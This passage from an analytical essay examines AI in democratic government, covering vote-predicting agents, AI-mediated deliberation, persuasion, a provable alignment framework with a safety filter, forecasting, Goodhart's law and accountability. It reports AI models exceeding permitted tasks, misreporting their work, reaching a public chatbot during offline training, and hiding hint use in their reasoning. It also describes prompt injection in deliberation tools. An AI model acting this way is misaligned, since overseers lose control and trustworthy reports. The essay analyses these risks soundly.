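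Some obvious remedies failed. Asking the model five times and taking the majority answer made almost no difference, because it repeated the same mistakes. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled the error for Native Americans. Withholding people's gender cut the largest gender error by 42%, but withholding their race moved the model's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters from almost exactly right to 18.5 points too low. A designer therefore can't make an agent fair simply by hiding sensitive information from it, and has to check the results for every group.

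Errors can also favour a party. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, a chatbot recommended parties to German voters. For just under 70% of voters, it chose the same party as an expert model, which picks the party closest to a voter on the issues she cares about most. The chatbot helped people with little education or interest in politics the most. But it recommended the AfD much more often than the expert model did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

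### Structured deliberation

Surveys, agents and behavioural data are all meant to record what people want now, whereas deliberation gives people a chance to work out what they want. Konya and colleagues want to measure considered preferences. They use Thomas Hobbes's idea that a person's will is the last preference left at the end of deliberation, just before acting. Lechterman describes a similar view among democratic theorists, who hold that people need to exchange reasons in public to separate their real convictions from impulses, prejudices and mistakes.

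The usual method is a citizens' assembly. Organisers choose members by lot so that they resemble the population. The members hear evidence from experts and campaigners, discuss it in small groups, and vote on recommendations. This is slow and expensive. If 100 people meet for four eight-hour days, they spend 3,200 hours on one issue. Summerfield and colleagues add that people who argue face to face sometimes care more about winning than agreeing.

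AI can make such discussions cheaper and more civil. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control. Participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and the quality of the conversation improved when they did.

The best-known attempt to let AI run a group's deliberation is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who based legitimacy on open discussion. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts many statements that the group might agree on, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule uses those rankings to pick a winner. The members criticise the winning statement in writing,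 the machine drafts new statements in response, and the members choose the one they prefer.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Many people changed their views, and groups ended up less divided. The best statements included minority objections as well as the majority's view. A later online assembly, representative of the British population, produced similar results.

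These results are encouraging, but 56% is a modest lead, and the mediators were ordinary participants whom the researchers had paid to do well, not professionals. The process may also not be deliberation in Habermas's sense, because the members write to a machine and never answer one another. They can't ask why somebody holds a view or hear what she has lost by holding it. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group could unite behind a false statement. It ranks statements using predictions about individuals, and if these are less accurate for minorities, their objections will count for less when it picks the winner. Finally, agreement on a statement may not settle a decision, since everybody might accept that "gambling adverts shouldn't target vulnerable people" and still disagree about the ban.

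Summerfield and colleagues worry that summaries by language models can leave out essential points or distort them. They describe another approach that produces a set of statements instead of one, with a mathematical guarantee that the set represents the group's range of opinion. This protects minorities better, but somebody still has to choose between the statements.

Participants can also try to manipulate the AI through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in a text it has to process. For example, a participant could add a line to their opinion telling the AI to ignore everyone else's. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied such attacks using data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment. Their success depended on how opinion was divided and on the rhetoric the attacker used. Gudiño-Rosero also tested defences, such as detecting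 suspicious texts and converting opinions into a structured form before the model reads them. The human chair of a citizens' assembly can be biased too, but would not follow a participant's written instruction to ignore everyone else.

### When asking changes the answer

A system that asks people what they want can also change what they want. The risk is greatest when it holds conversations, as an AI interviewer or mediator would. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive AI models and humans were in four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

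In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Those who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points further towards the proposal than people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had first opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group the human came from. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with an unrelated chat, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

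The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and people mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

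Hackenburg and colleagues tested an AI that was instructed to win people over to a fixed position, whereas a system that honestly collects wishes would have no such instruction. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text, and the only behaviour measured was how much of the £1 bonus they gave away. The study also didn't test what happens when somebody talks to the same system many times, as citizens would with an AI government. It therefore shows that a system which collects wishes could strongly influence them if somebody designed it to, but not that every such system will.

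AI could also sway people's views without anybody planning it. In the experiments on opinions, the AI persuaded people by giving them information, and a public system would probably brief citizens before asking for their views. A briefing with 30 facts for the ban and 10 against it may persuade people much as a campaign would. The same could happen if developers train a system to achieve high satisfaction ratings and it also talks to the people who give them. Convincing patients that a six-month wait for an operation is reasonable would raise the ratings as surely as hiring surgeons, and it would cost the government much less. Summerfield and colleagues mention the opposite fault, that language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. An interviewer that does this would leave people's mistakes uncorrected and make people feel more certain of them.

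Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's influence on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline only helps if the government waits, because a system that acts on people's answers the same afternoon does so when the influence is strongest. A safer design would put the same questions to a random group of citizens on a plain form, without any conversation, and publish how their answers differ from everyone else's. It would also ask some people again after several months. An organisation with no stake in the result should do both.

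### What errors do to a close vote

Suppose personal agents are right 75% of the time for a majority group and 60% of the time for a minority, which is within the range the tests suggest. The example below shows why that isn't accurate enough for a vote, even though wrong guesses in both directions should partly cancel out. It has 10,000 voters, and the agents are equally likely to be wrong about supporters and opponents of the gambling ban.

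| | Voters | Really support the ban | Agents vote for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 8,000 | 3,600 | 3,800 |
| Minority group | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | **5,100** | **4,900** |

In the minority group, the agents identify 900 of the 1,500 supporters and mistake 200 of the 500 opponents for supporters, which gives 1,100 votes for the ban. The same calculation gives 3,800 for the majority group. The citizens want the ban by 5,100 to 4,900, but their agents reject it by the same margin. If the agents' errors are independent, the ban would pass by chance only about 1% of the time.

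Errors pull every group's result towards an even split, and they pull harder where the agents are less accurate. If an agent is right with probability $a$, a group's lead for or against a proposal shrinks on average to

$$\text{predicted lead} = (2a - 1) \times \text{true lead}$$

For the majority group, $2a-1$ is 0.5, so its lead of 800 against the ban becomes 400. For the minority it is 0.2, so its lead of 1,000 for the ban becomes 200. A minority citizen's wish therefore counts 40% as much as a majority citizen's, although each has one agent with one vote. If the agents were right 75% of the time for both groups, the ban would pass by 5,050 to 4,950.

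A designer who knew the accuracy $a$ for each group could correct for this by dividing each predicted lead by $2a-1$. To find the accuracy, the government would have to ask a random sample from each group how they would vote. But dividing by 0.2 multiplies any random error by five. The correction also fails if the agents are wrong more often in one direction, as they were about Native American voters. An error of 13.5 points in a group of 2,000 moves 270 votes, and just over 100 are enough to reverse this result.

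Agents are much less likely to get the result wrong when a vote is lopsided. If 80% of both groups supported the ban, the agents would still pass it by about 63% to 37%. A government could therefore use agents to find the bills that most people agree on, and hold a real vote on the close ones.

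## Predicting what policies do and proving the system aligned

A government that knows what people want may not know which policy would achieve it. In the slides for their paper, Berdoz and Wattenhofer divide governing into two tasks: predicting how each course of action would affect society, and selecting the one that gives the most welfare. A computer that does the first task well can do the second by comparing numbers. The paper, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2024, works out how good the predictions must be for anyone to prove that the system will govern well.

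Suppose a country lets an AI system decide each year what share of its restaurants the tax office should audit. Audits cost money and annoy honest owners, but without them some owners would hide part of their takings, which would leave less for schools and hospitals. The system can choose from ten levels, ranging from 0% to 9%.

### Society as a sequence of states

Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe society as a Markov decision process, a standard model in AI research. At any moment society has a *state*, which includes the condition of every person and of everything around them. The system takes an action, here an audit level, and society moves to a new state. The new state is partly random, but the probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. Citizens then rate the new state, and one of the power means combines their ratings into a single number, the society's welfare $W$.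 This number is the *reward*, which the system tries to maximise.

Ending audits might please people this year and ruin the public finances later, so the system has to consider all future years. It adds up

$$W(s_1) + \gamma\,W(s_2) + \gamma^2\,W(s_3) + \dots$$

where $s_1$ is the state after the first decision, $s_2$ the state after the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, each year counts 90% as much as the year before. To count as aligned, the system must always maximise the expected value of this sum.

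No real system could do this exactly, because nobody knows the true probabilities or can ask every citizen about every possible state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore define a weaker standard, the *probably approximately aligned* policy, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Whatever state society is in, the policy's expected welfare must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, be within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. The name follows "probably approximately correct", a standard in machine learning theory.

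They prove that such policies can exist by describing one. To choose an audit level, the system would do the following:

1. For each of the ten levels, it uses its world model to draw a large number, $K$, of states that society might be in next year.
2. It asks a random sample of citizens, the *assessors*, to rate each of these imagined states, and combines the ratings with the welfare formula.
3. For each level it also draws a number, $C$, of possible next states and repeats the whole procedure from each of them, as if society were already there. It continues in this way for $H$ years into the future.
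4. It adds next year's welfare to the discounted welfare of the later years and picks the level with the highest total.

A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, but it can compute exactly what each move does to the board. This system can only estimate the effects of each action, and its score comes from surveys.

### How accurate the model has to be

The proof works if the world model is accurate enough. Berdoz and Wattenhofer measure its error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities $\hat p$ equal the true ones $p$ and grows as they move apart. For every state and every action, the error must satisfy

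$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) < \frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}{8\,\Delta\mathcal{W}^2}$$

where $\Delta\mathcal{W}$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible total welfare. The paper gives no worked example, so the figures that follow are own arithmetic from its formulas.

If ratings run from 0 to 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, total welfare ranges from 0 to 100. Suppose the society will accept a loss of 10 points, a tenth of this range. That is generous, since it equals making everybody one point less satisfied for ever. Even so, the error has to stay below 0.01 × 0.0001 / 8, or 0.000000125. A model that meets this condition can't be wrong about the probability of any event by more than 0.025 percentage points. If the true chance of a recession is 50%, the model's estimate has to be between 49.975% and 50.025%. The margin is narrower for rare events, about 0.005 percentage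 points for an event with a true chance of 1%.

The condition is stricter for a society that cares more about the future, because small errors in predicting next year carry into the predictions for every later year.

| Discount factor | Weight of a benefit ten years later | Model error must be below | Largest possible error in a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.000078 | 0.6 percentage points |
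| 0.9 | 35% | 0.000000125 | 0.025 percentage points |
| 0.97 | 74% | 0.000000001 | 0.002 percentage points |

An excellent model of what policies do could be enough for a government that nearly ignored everything beyond the next few years, but nobody knows how to build the model a government would need if it gave real weight to future people.

Checking the model would be hard too. Berdoz and Wattenhofer note that measuring its accuracy exactly requires knowing the true probabilities, and suggest using a cautious estimate instead. But even a rough measurement of a 50% chance to within 0.025 percentage points would take about four million repetitions of the same situation, and a country sets its audit level once a year. The condition must also hold for the state and action about which the model is most wrong. If the model gives zero probability to something that can happen, such as a new kind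 of epidemic, its error is infinite and the proof doesn't apply.

### The cost with a perfect model

Even with a perfect model, the system has to estimate the average result of each action from a sample of imagined states. With ten actions, the same tolerated loss and 95% confidence, the formulas require $K$ to be about 806 million. An assessor who rated one imagined state a second without a break would need about 25 years to rate next year's imagined states for a single audit level.

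In a country of ten million people that uses average welfare, the system would also need 99.4% of the population as assessors. The requirements are usually stricter for the other power means, and the proof doesn't cover the worst-off rule, because a sample may miss the worst-off person.

Then the system has to look 64 years ahead, branching every year into all the states it has drawn. The number of branches has more than 700 digits, while common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe have about 80. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call their method "computable", but they mean only that the amount of computation doesn't depend on how many states society could be in. They say they weren't trying to make it efficient.

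All these numbers come from a condition on the model that is sufficient, but not necessary, for the policy to be probably approximately aligned. The policy may still be very good if the model fails the condition. Suppose that auditing 5% of restaurants brings in £20 million more than auditing 1%, and costs £2 million more in wages. Auditing 5% is then better by £18 million, so a model that is wrong by £5 million still leads to the right choice.

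The proof also has to allow for the worst case, because it covers any society with any pattern of ratings. In this example, each welfare estimate must be accurate to about 0.0125 points on the ten-point scale. A survey of some 100,000 people would usually achieve that for a single estimate, but the method needs nearly everybody because an enormous number of estimates must all be that accurate at once. Later researchers could probably find a method that needs fewer people, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest that assumptions about how ratings are distributed might help.

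The system may do well in practice without the proof, but even with a good model it would have to earn trust from its record, as politicians do. Berdoz and Wattenhofer wanted to establish its alignment before it took office.

The guarantee assumes that the society's members, preferences and welfare formula never change, that the list of actions is finite, and that everybody's satisfaction has an upper and a lower limit. Ageing alone breaks the assumption about preferences, because a young restaurant owner, for example, will want a pension in 40 years.

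Berdoz and Wattenhofer think such policies are unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions, because they would only maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare". They add that a more efficient method might reduce the amount of sampling but wouldn't improve the world model.

### A filter against ruin

Their fallback requires much less. Another AI system, perhaps built on a large language model, proposes actions, and a filter blocks those that might lead to a *destructive* state. Society is in such a state if even the best possible policy could no longer bring total future welfare up to a chosen floor. The people who run the filter don't need to know how the other system reasons.

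The filter uses the same look-ahead method to estimate each action's total welfare and lets the action through only if the estimate is high enough. Suppose the floor is 50 out of 100, which means that some way of governing must still be able to keep people at an average of 5 out of 10. The bar is then made up of three numbers:

- 45 points for the floor, discounted by one year.
- 10 points, the highest rating possible next year, so that one wonderful year can't hide a ruinous future.
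- An allowance for errors in the model and in the sampling.

With unlimited sampling, each percentage point of possible error in the model's probabilities adds 20 points to the allowance (own arithmetic again, with a discount factor of 0.9). An action with an estimated total of 70, equal to a steady rating of 7, passes the filter if the possible error is at most 0.75 percentage points, which is 30 times what the main theorem allows. At one percentage point, the bar rises to 75 and the filter blocks the same action. Above about 4.5 percentage points, it blocks every action, even if the floor is zero, because the bar exceeds the best total any society could reach.

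When the filter blocks only some actions, their probability is divided among the remaining actions in proportion to their original probabilities. If the AI system would have chosen 5% audits with a probability of 50%, 9% audits with 20% and no audits with 30%, and the filter blocks the option of no audits, the other two rise to 71% and 29%. When the filter blocks every action, the system stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer can then guarantee, with high probability, that society isn't in a destructive state at that moment. But inaction could still lead to one later, for example if a government stopped acting at the start of an epidemic because its model was too uncertain.

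A filtered system can also govern badly indefinitely, because the filter ensures that some policy could still rescue society but doesn't make the system follow it. The guarantee covers only one decision at a time. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly approved, the probability of at least one such mistake in 100 decisions is about 63%.

The filter can help only if the AI system can act only through the listed actions, and evidence from 2026 suggests that leading models don't reliably respect such limits. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back the model because it went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and sometimes misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the UK AI Security Institute found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more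 likely than its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. It also reports that another OpenAI model, meant to work offline during training, found a way to reach a public chatbot.

### Learning taxes in a simulated economy

Researchers have tried more modest ways of letting AI design policy. The best known is the AI Economist, which a team mostly at the software company Salesforce built to set income tax. Higher taxes can make incomes more equal but can also discourage people from working. *The AI Economist* (2020) describes a simulated economy in which workers learn by trial and error how to earn as much as they can for the effort, and a planner learns in the same way which tax schedule gives the best result for society. The schedule has brackets, like the American federal income tax, and is the same for everybody. The workers and the planner start with no built-in knowledge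 of economics.

Training the planner and the workers together is difficult because the workers have to change their habits whenever the planner changes the tax, and their new habits then stop that tax from working. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the team had the workers adapt to random taxes before the planner joined in.

In a simple one-step economy, where economists can work out the best tax mathematically, the planner found almost exactly the same answer. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) reports that in more complicated economies, the taxes the planner learned led to higher total welfare and a better balance between equality and productivity than the tax systems used for comparison. The learned taxes also did well when workers behaved strategically.

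These results show that the method can find good taxes for the simulated economy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen welfare function and on the assumption that the simulation includes every way people can react. A real high earner can move abroad, hire an accountant or fund a campaign against the tax. If the simulated workers can't do any of this, the planner will set the top rate too high, and the simulation won't reveal the error.

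### Letting players vote on the rules

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues had small groups of real people play an investment game. Each player received some money and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and a rule then determined how much each player got back.

Suppose a rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and a poor player puts in both of his 2. A *strict egalitarian* rule pays them the same. A *libertarian* rule pays the rich player more because she put in more coins. A *liberal egalitarian* rule pays the poor player more because he gave a larger fraction of his coins. Under the strict egalitarian rule, people contributed less and less over the ten rounds of a game, presumably because they got the same share whatever they put in.

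Koster and colleagues then had an AI system design a rule that people would vote for, and its rule won a majority against the standard ones. Unlike with the AI Economist, no researcher had to choose a welfare formula, because the system learned from what players preferred. Players had also lived under the rules before they voted. But a game lasts ten rounds and the stakes are small. Citizens can't try out several pension systems before voting for one.

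### Simulated citizens

Since then, researchers have begun to fill simulated societies with language models. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes how quickly these simulations have grown, from a virtual town of 25 agents to platforms with thousands or even millions. In some economic simulations, the agents read news articles and policy announcements about inflation and interest rates, form expectations, and decide how much to spend and invest.

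*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) explains that in older simulations, the modeller had to write a rule for everything that might affect people's choices. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave, so it may produce reactions that the modeller didn't think of. For example, a model playing a restaurant owner after audits end might stop giving receipts to customers who pay in cash.

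*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets policymakers change such a simulation while it runs, see how individual agents and the whole crowd respond, read the agents' reasons, and compare the different ways events unfold. Used this way, a simulation helps policymakers think through a plan and notice what could go wrong with it, which requires much less accuracy than using the simulation to choose the plan.

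The evidence is weakest on accuracy. According to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, most of this work checks whether agents behave plausibly or reproduce controlled experiments, and doesn't compare their behaviour with real-world outcomes. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) reviews research by Bisbee and colleagues, who found that language models' answers can match the averages in human surveys but vary too little, change with the wording of the prompt, and show different relationships between people's traits and opinions than human surveys do.

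Too little variation among simulated people can lead to a different policy. Suppose 1,000 restaurants with equal takings would together hide 8% of their takings if audits stopped. If every simulated owner hides about 8%, it makes no difference which restaurants the tax office visits. In reality, 100 owners might hide 80% each and the rest nothing. The average would still be 8%, but the tax office should spend its time looking for those 100.

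*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that simulation is useful where real experiments would be impossible, unethical or too expensive, but that AI agents alone are not yet enough for it. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) goes further and opposes using these simulations for consequential decisions without clear limits. It argues that nobody should treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical result, that developers should involve the people they simulate, and that somebody should be accountable for the simulation. On this view, the tax office should consult some immigrant restaurant owners before simulating them.

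### Forecasting real events

AI has made faster progress at forecasting real events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were now statistically indistinguishable from "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of forecasting. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern unusual events and so require judgement as well as data. In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, for the first time, and others took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

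The comparison with humans isn't quite fair, because ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. *Not So Fast* emphasises this problem. Its publisher, Good Judgment, sells human forecasting and so has a stake in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on another leaderboard, FutureEval. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens the tournament wins to exhibition matches but says nobody can easily dismiss AI forecasters any longer.

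Governments have started to take an interest in AI prediction. Mantic, a British company in the field, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

Forecasters in these contests usually predict whether something will happen, but a government needs to know what will happen *if* it acts, for example if the tax office audits more restaurants. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains why such conditional questions are harder. About a year before that post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts quoted in the post expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best humans.

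Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose governments usually increase audits after a scandal, when tax evasion is already high. Somebody who asks "If the country audits more next year, will evasion be high?" should get the answer yes, even though audits reduce evasion. But the tax office wants to know what the audits *cause*. A forecaster can get closer to this by comparing cases that differ in their audits but are alike in everything else, including whether there was a scandal, and an AI system can work through thousands of such comparisons. Nobody has shown how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing it in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens.

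Long-range forecasts are even harder to test, because the results take years to arrive. With a discount factor of 0.9, about 35% of the weight in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's sum lies more than ten years away. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated the progress of AI. Astral Codex Ten suggests that their usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, may work badly when the past is a poor guide. A government planning for jobs or tax revenue over the next 20 years has the same problem.

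### When people react to the policy

A policy can change the behaviour that a model learned from past data. Suppose that for ten years the tax office has audited between 4% and 6% of restaurants, and owners have hidden about 8% of their takings every year. A model fitted to these data shows no connection between audits and evasion, so it predicts that ending audits would save the inspectors' wages without reducing tax revenue. But owners declared most of their takings because they might get caught. Once they know that nobody will check, many will declare much less, and the prediction will be wrong even though the model fitted every past year.

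The economist Robert Lucas turned this into a general criticism of economic models in 1976. Patterns in past data partly reflect what people expected the government to do. If the government changes its policy, people change their expectations and then their behaviour, so the old patterns no longer hold. More data of the same kind doesn't help. For example, 100 years of data with audit rates around 5% would contain no more information about how people behave without audits than 10 years would.

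The theorem about aligned policies requires accuracy for every action on the list, but the *Lucas critique* in economics suggests that a model will make its worst errors about actions nobody has tried. The critique doesn't refute the theorem, since the true probabilities could account for people's reactions.

In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's framework, what happens next depends on the current state and action, but real people also respond to what they think the system will do later. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave an example in 1977. A government would prefer nobody to build houses on a flood plain, and says it won't build dams there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them, so they build. A system that always takes the action with the highest future welfare would also build the dams. Each dam would be the right decision once the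 houses existed, but everybody would have been better off if the system had been able to rule out dams in advance.

Lucas proposed modelling things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's aims and the limits on what they can do, and working out their behaviour from these. The AI Economist follows this approach, because its simulated workers learn new habits under each tax. It still can't predict reactions that the simulation doesn't allow.

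Trials are another remedy. The tax office could choose 50 towns at random, end restaurant audits in half of them, and see what the owners do. Berdoz and Wattenhofer exclude this kind of exploration because it can be costly or impossible in critical decisions. They are right about a war or a pension reform, but a year without restaurant audits in 25 towns would do little harm. The government would also learn more about this question from the trial than from any amount of old data. However, the owners might behave better than under a permanent change, because they would know the inspectors could come back.

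### When a measure becomes a target

Even a system that predicted everything correctly would need a number to maximise, and that number can diverge from what people care about. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. *Goodhart's law*, as people now usually put it, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

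A system that picks the policy with the highest estimated benefit will tend to overestimate that benefit, partly through ordinary error. Suppose ten policies would each give people an average satisfaction of 6 out of 10, and the system's estimate for each is typically off by one point in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average, though the chosen policy still gives people 6. With 1,000 such policies, the highest estimate would be about 9.2, and people would still get 6. Searching through more options therefore makes the estimate for the chosen policy less reliable, unless the system's designers correct for this.

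It also happens because people respond to the target. If the system rewards the tax office for the number of violations it finds, inspectors will visit small cafés with untidy receipts and avoid the chain whose accountants have hidden millions. They will find more violations but collect less tax. The number of violations may have been a good measure of the inspectors' work before it became a target.

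Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem allows for errors in the world model and in the sampling, so it covers the first of these problems. It doesn't cover a gap between people's ratings and how well their lives go, because it treats the ratings as welfare. If assessors rate a future without audits highly because they haven't thought about how losing audits would affect their hospital, the system can satisfy every condition of the proof and still lead them into a future they will regret.

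Gaming is especially hard to prevent in a government run by AI. Citizens need a published rule to check the system against, but publishing it also shows restaurant chains and tax inspectors exactly which number to manipulate. Keeping the formula secret would make it harder to game, but citizens would then be ruled by a system they couldn't check.

A better solution is to publish the formula and check the results with a measure that nobody gains from improving. An independent statistics office could audit a few hundred randomly chosen restaurants each year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and the results would not affect anybody's pay or budget. If the system's own figures keep improving while the random audits find more hidden money, something is wrong with the target.

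## Keeping someone answerable and keeping the power to withdraw

Random audits can reveal that an AI government is maximising the wrong number, but they don't make anyone explain the mistake or stop it. Democracies normally rely on accountability for that, which Bovens defines in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as explanation, questioning, and judgement that may bring consequences.

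Bovens distinguishes accountability from consultation because consultation happens before a decision and accountability comes afterwards. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's system, citizens rate possible futures before the system acts, so they would be consulted, but the system would not be accountable to them.

### A closed ward and two decision-makers

Suppose a health minister closes a small town's maternity ward, and the next winter a baby dies in an ambulance on the way to another hospital.

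A minister who closes a maternity ward has to explain why to parliament. She might say that it handled so few births that the staff were losing their skills. An AI system that made the same decision could also give a reason, but that reason might have little to do with how it made the decision. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. That model is now old, and ministers also invent respectable reasons after the event. But a minister's explanation can be checked against her emails and her officials' accounts, while a system's written reasoning may be the only readable evidence of how it reached a decision.

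Parliament can then ask the minister whether she knew that the road floods in winter, and compare her answer with what her officials say. An AI system is easier to question in one respect, because a committee can run it again with different facts, which it can't do with a minister. If the system still closes the ward when there are 600 births a year instead of 300, the number of births probably wasn't the reason. But the committee would need experts to design such tests, as well as the version of the system that made the decision, which the supplier may have since replaced.

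An AI system differs most from a minister in the consequences it can face. A minister may have to resign, and Bovens counts even having to explain herself in front of television cameras as a consequence. The possibility of being punished matters more than the punishment, since it gives her a reason to be careful before she closes the ward. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that bureaucracies need officials who respond to penalties, as humans do because they value their time, rank and income. An AI system has no career to lose, and retraining it or switching it off may prevent a second death but does not penalise it. Engineers could train it to avoid being shut down, but that might also teach it to conceal its mistakes.

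Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses central banks to show how one link can make up for a weakness in another. A central bank may be vague about its reasoning, but legislators with economists on their staff can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually appoint a new one. Rost argues that if an AI system were far more capable than people, all the links would fail together, because each depends on overseers who can judge its work for themselves. The argument concerns a hypothetical superintelligence and applies less to a system whose decisions parliament can check against a published formula.

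### The responsibility gap

If the AI system can't answer for the closed ward, perhaps a person can. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. This works well for ordinary products. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

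Machines that learn are different. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his company loses money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. A neural network also doesn't store what it has learned as a list that someone could read. Matthias uses the term *responsibility gap* for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

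His argument shows that nobody may deserve blame for a particular output, but somebody could still have to answer for it. Matthias notes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. In the same way, a government that lets an unpredictable system close maternity wards has made a choice that parliament can question. Ministers already answer for mistakes by officials they have never met. Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI must make responsibility disappear. They call arrangements where it does disappear "ethics sinks", and trace them to decisions about how to design the technology and the institution that uses it.

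Blaming the nearest person is a poor way to close the gap. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though he had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming this person protects the system, and often the people who designed and managed it.

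One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and other readings led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe that started the accident, and the designers had built a control room that didn't show the state of the reactor.

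Elish also mentions the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

A civil servant could easily end up in the same position. If he has to approve 2,000 of a system's benefit decisions in a 40-hour week, he has 72 seconds for each, and his signature will be on any that ruin a family.

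### Robodebt

The Australian government ran an automated scheme, *Robodebt*, from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Federal Court judgment by Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes how it worked. The scheme took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over a period to get an assumed fortnightly income, and compared this with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. If they didn't provide enough information, the government declared a debt.

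Spreading income evenly can create false debts for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while she was on benefits from January to June. The scheme would spread the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights and assume that she had earned A$1,000 in each, so she would seem to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while she was on benefits.

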